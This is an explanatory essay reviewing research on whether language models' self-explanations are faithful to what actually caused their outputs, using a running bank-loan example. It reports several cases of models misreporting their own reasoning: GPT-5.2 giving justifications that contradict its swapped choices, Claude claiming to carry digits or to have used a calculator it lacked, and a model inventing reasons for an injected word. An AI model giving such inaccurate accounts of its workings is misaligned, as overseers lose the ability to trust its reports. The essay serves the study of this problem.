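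The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors predict the wrong answer after reading it. Rates ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4%. These rates may include cases in which the predictors would have been wrong anyway, but in other cases the explanation clearly misled them. For example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and justified this by the principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve into the men.

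In the income dataset, explanations were more often misleading when two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Misleading explanations didn't generally come from hiding sensitive characteristics. In one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction of a person's income when race and marital status changed, though its explanation had mentioned neither.

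Each model answered each question only once, so some wrong predictions could be due to random sampling. To check this, the researchers had two of the models answer the questions repeatedly. A predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B, compared with the 35.6% measured, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9%. Sampling therefore explains only a minority of the wrong predictions.

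#### Why a useful explanation may not state a cause

An explanation can improve predictions of a model's output without naming a cause of that output. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants by postcode, and most of the applicants it refuses have employment gaps. The explanation "because of the employment gap" will help someone predict the model's decisions when two applicants differ in both postcode and employment gap, even though the gap has no effect. Pairs of real records preserve such correlations, which is partly why they are realistic, but this also makes them worse at separating causes than edits to a single factor.

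An explanation can also help by correcting a predictor's tendency to predict changes that don't happen. Without explanations, the predictors said the model would change its answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where it didn't. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy from the explanations, while the other three gained about 11 or 12. So part of the measured gain depends on how inaccurate the predictor is without explanations.

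### Explanations from another model

If any sensible explanation would help a predictor, an explanation from another model should help just as much. The researchers tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family and chose predictors from outside the explaining model's family.

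| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its answers than another model's explanations, even when the other model was generally stronger. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short tenure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited a combination of low salary, entry-level position, age and education. When the researchers described a similar employee with more education and longer tenure, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right about the model's answer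 after reading its own explanation and wrong after reading the other model's.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that models have privileged access, meaning information about their own workings that an outside observer with the same text lacks. Some of this advantage could come from models seeing their own chain of thought. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce one by default, still had an advantage, though the smallest of the five.

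In the same comparison, about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to the first model's computation. Anyone who knows how such questions are usually decided could therefore supply most of what makes these explanations useful.

Even the remaining tenth may not come from introspection. The other model had agreed with the first on one question, but it hadn't studied the first model's answers to other questions. An outside explainer that had read hundreds of those answers might have learned that GPT-5.2 gives weight to length of service, and explained its answer just as well. A stricter comparison would give the outside explainer those answers.

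### Whether people predict any better

The predictors in these experiments were models, although justifications are usually meant for people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and models as predictors. A model answered a yes-or-no question such as "Do all birds fly?", and they then altered the question, for example by replacing "all" with "some". The predictors guessed the model's answer to the altered question, first without its explanation and then with it. Some explanations were chains of thought, and others were post-hoc justifications that the model gave when asked to defend its answer.

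Models acting as observers predicted more accurately with either post-hoc justifications or chains of thought. Post-hoc justifications helped slightly more, raising accuracy by an average of 31.5 percentage points for a weaker observer and 15.6 for a stronger one. The observers could decide that the first answer gave no basis for a prediction, so some of the gain may come from predicting more often.

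The results for people were much less encouraging. The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, though some of that rise may have come from seeing the question a second time. Still, a loan officer may feel sure that she understands the bank's model after reading its justifications, yet be hardly better at predicting its next recommendation.

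Participants also gave reasons for their predictions. They did well when the model's explanation stated a rule that covered the new question, but a persuasive detail could lead them to abandon a correct guess. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly expected the model to call police work dangerous.

The results also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. People gained up to 6 percentage points on some kinds of alteration and lost 2 on another. Hong and Roth claim only that the explanations can help an observer, not that they are faithful, and their evidence that the explanations help people is weak.

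### Asking a model what would change its answer

Researchers can also let the model choose which cause to test. In a counterfactual self-explanation, a model makes the smallest edit to a text that it predicts will reverse its answer. The researchers then give it the edited text and check whether its answer changes. In the loan example, the model might close the gap in the applicant's dates. If it still answers "Refuse" when given the edited file, the edit has failed to reverse the answer. Researchers can see this without interpreting a because-clause.

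Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tried this with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. The models ran without random sampling, so any change in an answer had to come from the edit.

Success depended mostly on model size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits reversed its answer 4% of the time, and the largest model's edits 89% of the time. For Qwen, the figures were 12% and 87%. Averaged over the models and tasks, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

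However, asking a model for its reasons first made its edits look more sensible to people without making them more faithful. In this version, the model listed the words that it said had caused its answer and then edited only those. On film reviews, this raised the share of Qwen 2.5 32B's edits that matched human evidence from 43% to 60%, but lowered its success rate at reversing the answer from 92% to 82%. The restriction may have made the task harder, but if the listed words had caused the answer, changing them should usually have been enough to reverse it.

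A successful edit shows that something it changed affected the output, but not that the model had identified what produced its first answer. In the researchers' example, a model turns "dull, predictable" into "engaging, enjoyable". Any model that can tell a good review from a bad one could make this edit for any other model. An edit can also change more than it needs to. If the loan model closes the gap and replaces the postcode, and "Refuse" becomes "Approve", the applicant still doesn't know which change reversed the decision. The auditor would have to undo each change separately, and even this could mislead her if the causes were redundant.

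All of these tests work best on factors that appear in the input. In "91 is not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91", the equation appears only in the output, so researchers cannot remove it from the question. A model asked for the smallest change that would reverse its answer could replace 91 with 97, but it would then answer "prime" whether it looks for factors or has memorized which numbers are prime. Predicting the model's other answers is more informative, because if the equation describes its method, it should also do well on unfamiliar numbers. But a model can look for factors in one case and rely on memory in another, so researchers would need evidence from inside the network to find out whether it multiplied 7 by 13 this time.

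## Whether a model can know what caused its answer

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of an employment gap and outputs "because of the employment gap". The justification is true, but a loan officer who had never seen the model might have guessed the same, because gaps are a common reason for refusing loans. For the model to know what caused its answer, even in a thin sense of "know", its justification has to depend on the cause it names.

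### Being right by luck

If the gap caused 90 of the bank's last 100 refusals and the postcode caused the other 10, a model that always cited the gap as the cause would be right 90% of the time. But it would cite the gap whatever the cause, so no one could use its justifications to tell which refusals the postcode caused.

Pearl's "do" notation can express what is missing. Keep the file and the output "Refuse" the same, and suppose an engineer can alter the network so that either the gap or the postcode causes the refusal. The justification depends on the cause if

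P(names the gap | do(gap is the cause)) > P(names the gap | do(postcode is the cause))

For the model that always blames the gap, both probabilities are 1, so it fails.

The file has to stay the same because a model could otherwise pass just by reading it. If an auditor deletes the gap from the file, the model will probably stop mentioning the gap, but that shows only that the justification depends on the gap being in the file.

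*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes accurate reports from grounded ones. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual type of network behind language models, because training taught it to say so. A report counts as introspective only if it also depends on the internal state it describes, and if the model registered that state internally before reporting it.

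### How well people know why they chose

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know what caused their choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference.

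Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices with a theory about what usually causes such choices, and are right only when the theory is. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with 128 students, who assessed a woman applying for a job. The researchers varied facts about her, such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee. The students then estimated how much each fact had influenced them, while outsiders who had only a brief description guessed how much each would. The students' estimates closely matched the outsiders' guesses but, for most of the judgements, didn't match the real effects. When the students were accurate, as they were about what influenced their judgements of the applicant's intelligence, the outsiders were equally accurate.

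Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that these studies measured "real effects" as differences between groups, while each student saw only one version of the applicant. A student who said that the spilled coffee had influenced her could be right about herself even if it made no difference on average. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people tend to theorise when asked a general "why" question afterwards, and that they answer more accurately when asked promptly what they were paying attention to.

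Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned whether the passers-by should have named position as the cause of their choice. People may have looked at the stockings from left to right and favoured each new pair unless an earlier one was better. Position would then have affected the choice only by setting the order of inspection, so someone who denied choosing by position may have been right about the immediate cause.

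The choice-blindness experiment of Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoids some of these objections. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even when later reports of suspicion are included. One man explained that he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

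The earrings can't have caused his choice. The researchers compared explanations of swapped and unswapped choices and found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that people may construct explanations of their real choices in the same way, since true and false explanations can sound alike. Some participants may have had only a weak preference, or may have been saying what they liked about the photograph in front of them. Others gave reasons that fitted the missing photograph, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn, so they evidently remembered something about the original choice.

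### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model lacks access to how it produced its output, so it can't explain it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain how a model produced an output, a text has to reflect facts about that process, such as the training data, weights or internal activity involved.
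2. When someone asks for an explanation, the model generates it in another run, predicting tokens as before.
3. The facts about the first run are not available in the second.
4. So the explanation can't reflect them.

Sarkar calls models' explanations of their own outputs "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are meant to explain. He thinks asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help. The request may affect the answer, but the explanation still has no basis in the mechanism that produces it.

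Sarkar's argument depends on its third premise, which Sarkar states as an "if". A common defence of the premise is that, to know what caused its answer, a model would have to replay its earlier computation inside the new one. On this view, once the model has output "Refuse", only the word remains, and the model has to interpret it as an outside reader would.

### What attention makes available

This misdescribes how the networks work. In the step called attention, each layer scores how relevant the earlier tokens are and mixes in information from the lists of numbers the network holds for them. Programs usually store what this step needs to avoid recomputing it. So when the model generates the words after "Refuse", its layers can still draw on the internal activity from processing the employment dates, the postcode and the last token before "Refuse", where it computed the probability of refusing.

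So the network doesn't have to replay anything inside the new computation. Even if the program deletes the stored numbers, running the same network on the same text produces them again, apart from rounding. Attention in these models uses only the current token and earlier ones, so adding a justification doesn't change the activity for the tokens before it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Claude models, uses the fact that a small change to the activity at one token does affect later tokens.

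Sarkar's third premise is therefore false of internal activity, as long as the explanation follows in the same context as the answer. It is closer to the truth about training data and weights. Computing with its weights doesn't give the network a description of them.

The network also has incomplete access to its earlier activity. At each later token, a layer can use only what the network had computed by the same depth at earlier tokens. The last layer's result affects later tokens only through the token that the program picks. The activity that represents the gap doesn't itself indicate how much the gap contributed to the refusal. The network would have to learn to work that out, and training that rewards convincing explanations does little to encourage this.

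Sometimes the activity that produced the answer is gone. If the software discards the model's reasoning before the loan officer asks "Why?", the network processes "Refuse" again without that reasoning in its context, so its activity will differ from the activity that led to the recommendation. If the software passes the conversation to another model, the new model has only its own activity to draw on. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that any model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier replies. To reduce this problem, they ask the model to give the output and the report in a single response.

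Models may have access to their earlier activity without using it when they describe themselves. An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, similar to the one with the swapped photographs, tested whether they use it. Researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When the researchers also added activity representing bread to the network at earlier tokens, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it.

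The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer depended on its earlier internal activity, a dependence that Sarkar's argument rules out. But the reason the model gave was made up. A model may be able to detect that an output fits what it was computing but not say why it produced that output. The ability is also unreliable. In a related test, researchers added internal activity for a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time.

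### Adding 36 and 59

Another way to check a model's account is to trace the computation that produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers didn't find the network using it.

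In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices. They didn't ask the models for explanations, but models that learned to explain from human text probably wouldn't describe addition this way. Neither of the two accounts of how models add involves carrying the 1. The accounts are quite different, but a network may have more than one correct description.

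A model that writes "I multiplied 7 by 13, and that is how I reached the answer" after its answer could have learned that sentence from people without ever using the method it describes.

Tracing can also confirm a model's account. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it took the square root of 64, and the trace suggested that it did. For the cosine of 23423, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. Both accounts were chains of thought, not post-hoc justifications.

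The same researchers found a simple self-report that does depend on an internal state. When asked for a paper by a little-known researcher, the model replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. Internal activity for unfamiliar names promoted this reply, and activity for familiar names suppressed it. When the researchers boosted the "familiar" activity for a made-up person, the model stopped declining to say which sport he played and named one at random. Its reports of ignorance therefore depend on whether a name is familiar rather than directly on what information the model has. For example, when asked for a paper by the well-known researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named one that he hadn't written.

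### What a model is able to put into words

If only some internal activity can reach a model's words, a model could report some causes of its output but not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises for a general audience, supports this. Its researchers wanted to find the activity that makes a model ready to output a particular word, either immediately or later. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which averages the effect of small changes in activity:

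J = average of ∂(final-layer activity at this or a later token) ÷ ∂(activity at a given layer and token)

The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts because activity can lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Multiplying a layer's activity by J, then converting the result into word scores the same way the network's final step does, gives a list of words that this activity tends to make the model say.

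The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In other cases, the lens showed that a model had noticed a bug in some code or recognised a trick in a set of search results.

Only a small part of the network's activity is available for reports. When the researchers suppressed it, the models could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the activity that the training had added largely undid the improvement. This suggests that the activity available for reports also helps guide what a model does.

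In the loan file, the gap might influence the refusal through activity that the model can put into words, while the postcode shifts the probabilities through the rest of the network. The model could then report the gap's influence but not the postcode's. If the postcode decided the refusal, the model would have to guess the cause, and the gap would be the obvious guess. The study doesn't test this case. The lens shows words that the model is ready to use, but a justification containing them may still be false.

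The tool looks only for concepts that a single token can express, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. The website Neuronpedia has results for open models, and the blog post *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on one of these models. Such demonstrations can confirm that the tool runs on other models, but separate tests are needed for the claim that models can report only the part of their activity that the tool finds.

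### Working out a cause from the output

A model might also learn about its own workings by reading what it has written. Comșa and Shanahan count a report made this way as introspection if it is accurate and causally linked to the internal state it describes. In one of their two examples, a Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included having "read the poem aloud several times". The model can't read aloud, and they conclude that it was imitating human writers.

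In the other report, the model judged its own temperature, a setting it could not access directly. At a low temperature it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and judged its temperature low because the sentence was plain and factual. At a high temperature it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and judged its temperature high. Comșa and Shanahan accept these reports as introspection in a minimal sense, because the temperature affected the style of the sentence, which in turn affected the report.

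Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and a causal process links his fever to his report, but he hasn't introspected. They propose that a model introspects only if it finds out about its internal states more reliably than any outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

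They also tested the temperature reports on four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a further test, each model judged its own temperature and other models' temperatures from their sentences. The models were no better than chance overall, and no better at judging themselves than at judging others.

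The two definitions suit different purposes. Someone who only wants to know the temperature needn't care whether the model inferred it from a sentence, provided the report is reliable. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) stresses that only privileged access would give us information that outside observers can't infer for themselves.

For the loan justification, the two requirements are nearly the same. A high temperature shows in a sentence's style, but the word "Refuse" looks the same whether the gap or the postcode caused it. An outsider who has only the file and the output can't tell which one did. A justification that depends on the cause would have to draw on information from inside the network.

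### Reports without clues in the text

Researchers have therefore looked for self-knowledge that a model couldn't get from the text. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They did this better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, and the paper concluded that they had privileged access to it. But a model can predict its answer by starting to compute it, without finding out what causes that answer.

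Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise another difficulty. A model may predict itself better than it predicts others simply because any two models differ. They controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, they measured which one a model was more likely to produce:

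direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If models had access to their own probabilities, a model's stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match a very similar model's. Similar models matched one another well, but a model matched itself no better. A second experiment, on predicting words, had the same result. These models hadn't been trained to report on themselves, and results on grammar may be a poor guide to how models report reasons for decisions, but the comparison with a very similar model is an unusually strict test.

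Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, obtained a more positive result by giving models new causes for their decisions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made by 100 imaginary agents. "Macbeth", for example, was choosing a flat. Each agent gave five attributes, such as ceiling height, random weights between −100 and 100, and chose the option with the higher score:

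score = sum of (weight × value of the attribute)

The models saw the choices but not the weights behind them. An agent was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not use common sense to guess its preferences. The researchers then worked out the weights the models were using from the models' new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute.

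The reported weights correlated with the weights the models used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for agents whose weights hadn't appeared in those examples. It also improved reports about preferences the researchers hadn't instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best comparable result for people is about 0.80.

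This comes closer to the required dependence than most of the evidence, since changing the models' preferences changed their reports. But training may have produced the decisions and the reports separately. Training on Macbeth's choices could have made a model choose low ceilings and, as a side effect, report that low ceilings matter. The report and the decision would then share a cause, but the report wouldn't depend on how the model made the decision. Plunkett and colleagues recognise this possibility and don't claim that the models introspect. Their models also reported general preferences, while the applicant wants to know what caused one particular refusal.

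### Rewarding a model for naming what mattered

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models on particular outputs. In one of their illustrations, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is added before "stayed late", the model instead answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word.

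The reward follows this rule:

reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the added factor exactly when that factor changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

During training, the model received the altered question with its answer already given and had to explain that answer, so its explanations were post-hoc justifications. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the additions changed the answer. A model that mentioned every addition, or none, would therefore earn the reward only half the time.

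The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, with either inserted words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The measure was the simpler of Siegel and colleagues' two correlational scores. Scores reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on inserted words, and 0.66 and 0.61 on hints. A score of 0.66 would mean agreement in about 83% of cases if explanations mentioned the factor half the time. The explanations became shorter, but the models didn't start copying out the question.

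Another version of the training taught the models only to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. On inserted words, their scores rose from around zero to about 0.54 and 0.55. Yet when asked to explain an answer, these models often wrote that the word hadn't affected it, even though they had become better at detecting such influence. For hints, the paper reports identical scores for the two kinds of training, so one pair may be a mistake.

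The rewarded models also did well on questions from other datasets, but training on one kind of addition, inserted words or hints, hardly helped them with the other. Llama, trained only on inserted words, scored 0.18 on hints. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on hints didn't help either model with inserted words.

Before training began, Cheah and colleagues labelled which additions changed the answer, and they didn't update these labels as the models changed. They acknowledge that a trained model's decisions may have drifted towards the old labels. In that case, part of the improvement would come from decisions changing to fit the explanations rather than the reverse.

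Experiments that insert words or hints also test only a narrow range of causes. In 2026, another team collected unexpected behaviour from models responding to thousands of real user prompts. An AI agent then edited each prompt until it found what had caused the behaviour. In one case, a model kept misreading the range of a simple computer function. Renaming two of the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" almost eliminated the error, so the misleading names had caused it.

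The team trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour, and this skill carried over to hints, which the training hadn't included. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Only the largest model, with 397 billion parameters, clearly improved at acknowledging hints that had mattered, from 0.59 to 0.68 on a scale where chance is 0.5. When other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits, weaker predictors improved and stronger ones got worse.

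### Self-access or a better theory

A model could improve at these tasks by learning to consult its own internal activity, or by learning a theory of how it usually behaves, as an observer would. To find out which, the second team trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same examples of Qwen's behaviour to predict it, then did the same for Llama's behaviour. In both cases, the model predicting the other's behaviour did as well as the model predicting its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts, did about as well.

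This favours the theory explanation, and resembles Nisbett and Bellows's finding that outsiders guessed as well as the students. But other researchers had found an advantage for self-prediction using hints and the same two models, and nobody has explained the difference. Both models are also small. And a model might have some access to its own activity but not need it, because the text already allows good predictions. Cheah and colleagues didn't train an outsider on the same rewards, so their results can't settle the question.

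A good theory of its own habits can still help a model explain its answers, but an explanation based only on those habits will probably be wrong when an answer had an unusual cause. Similarly, a loan officer who has worked beside a colleague for years may predict which applications he will refuse and correctly say why. But she is relying on what he usually does, so if he refused one applicant for an unusual reason, her explanation will probably be wrong.

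A theory can also go out of date. Suppose the bank trains its model to explain its refusals and later retrains it to ignore postcodes. If the model relies on a theory from the earlier training, it may keep citing postcodes until someone gives it new examples. If it consults its own activity, its justifications should change along with its decisions. This test would leave some doubt, because the retraining might alter the justifications directly, as it might have done for Macbeth's ceilings.

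A better test would change the model's activity while it reads a single file, without changing its weights. Researchers could suppress the activity through which the gap affects the recommendation and strengthen the activity through which the postcode does, so that the model still outputs "Refuse" but because of the postcode. Neither a theory of its usual behaviour nor the side effects of past training would lead the model to name the postcode in that case. If it reliably named the postcode after this intervention, and named the gap without it, its justification would depend on what caused the refusal.
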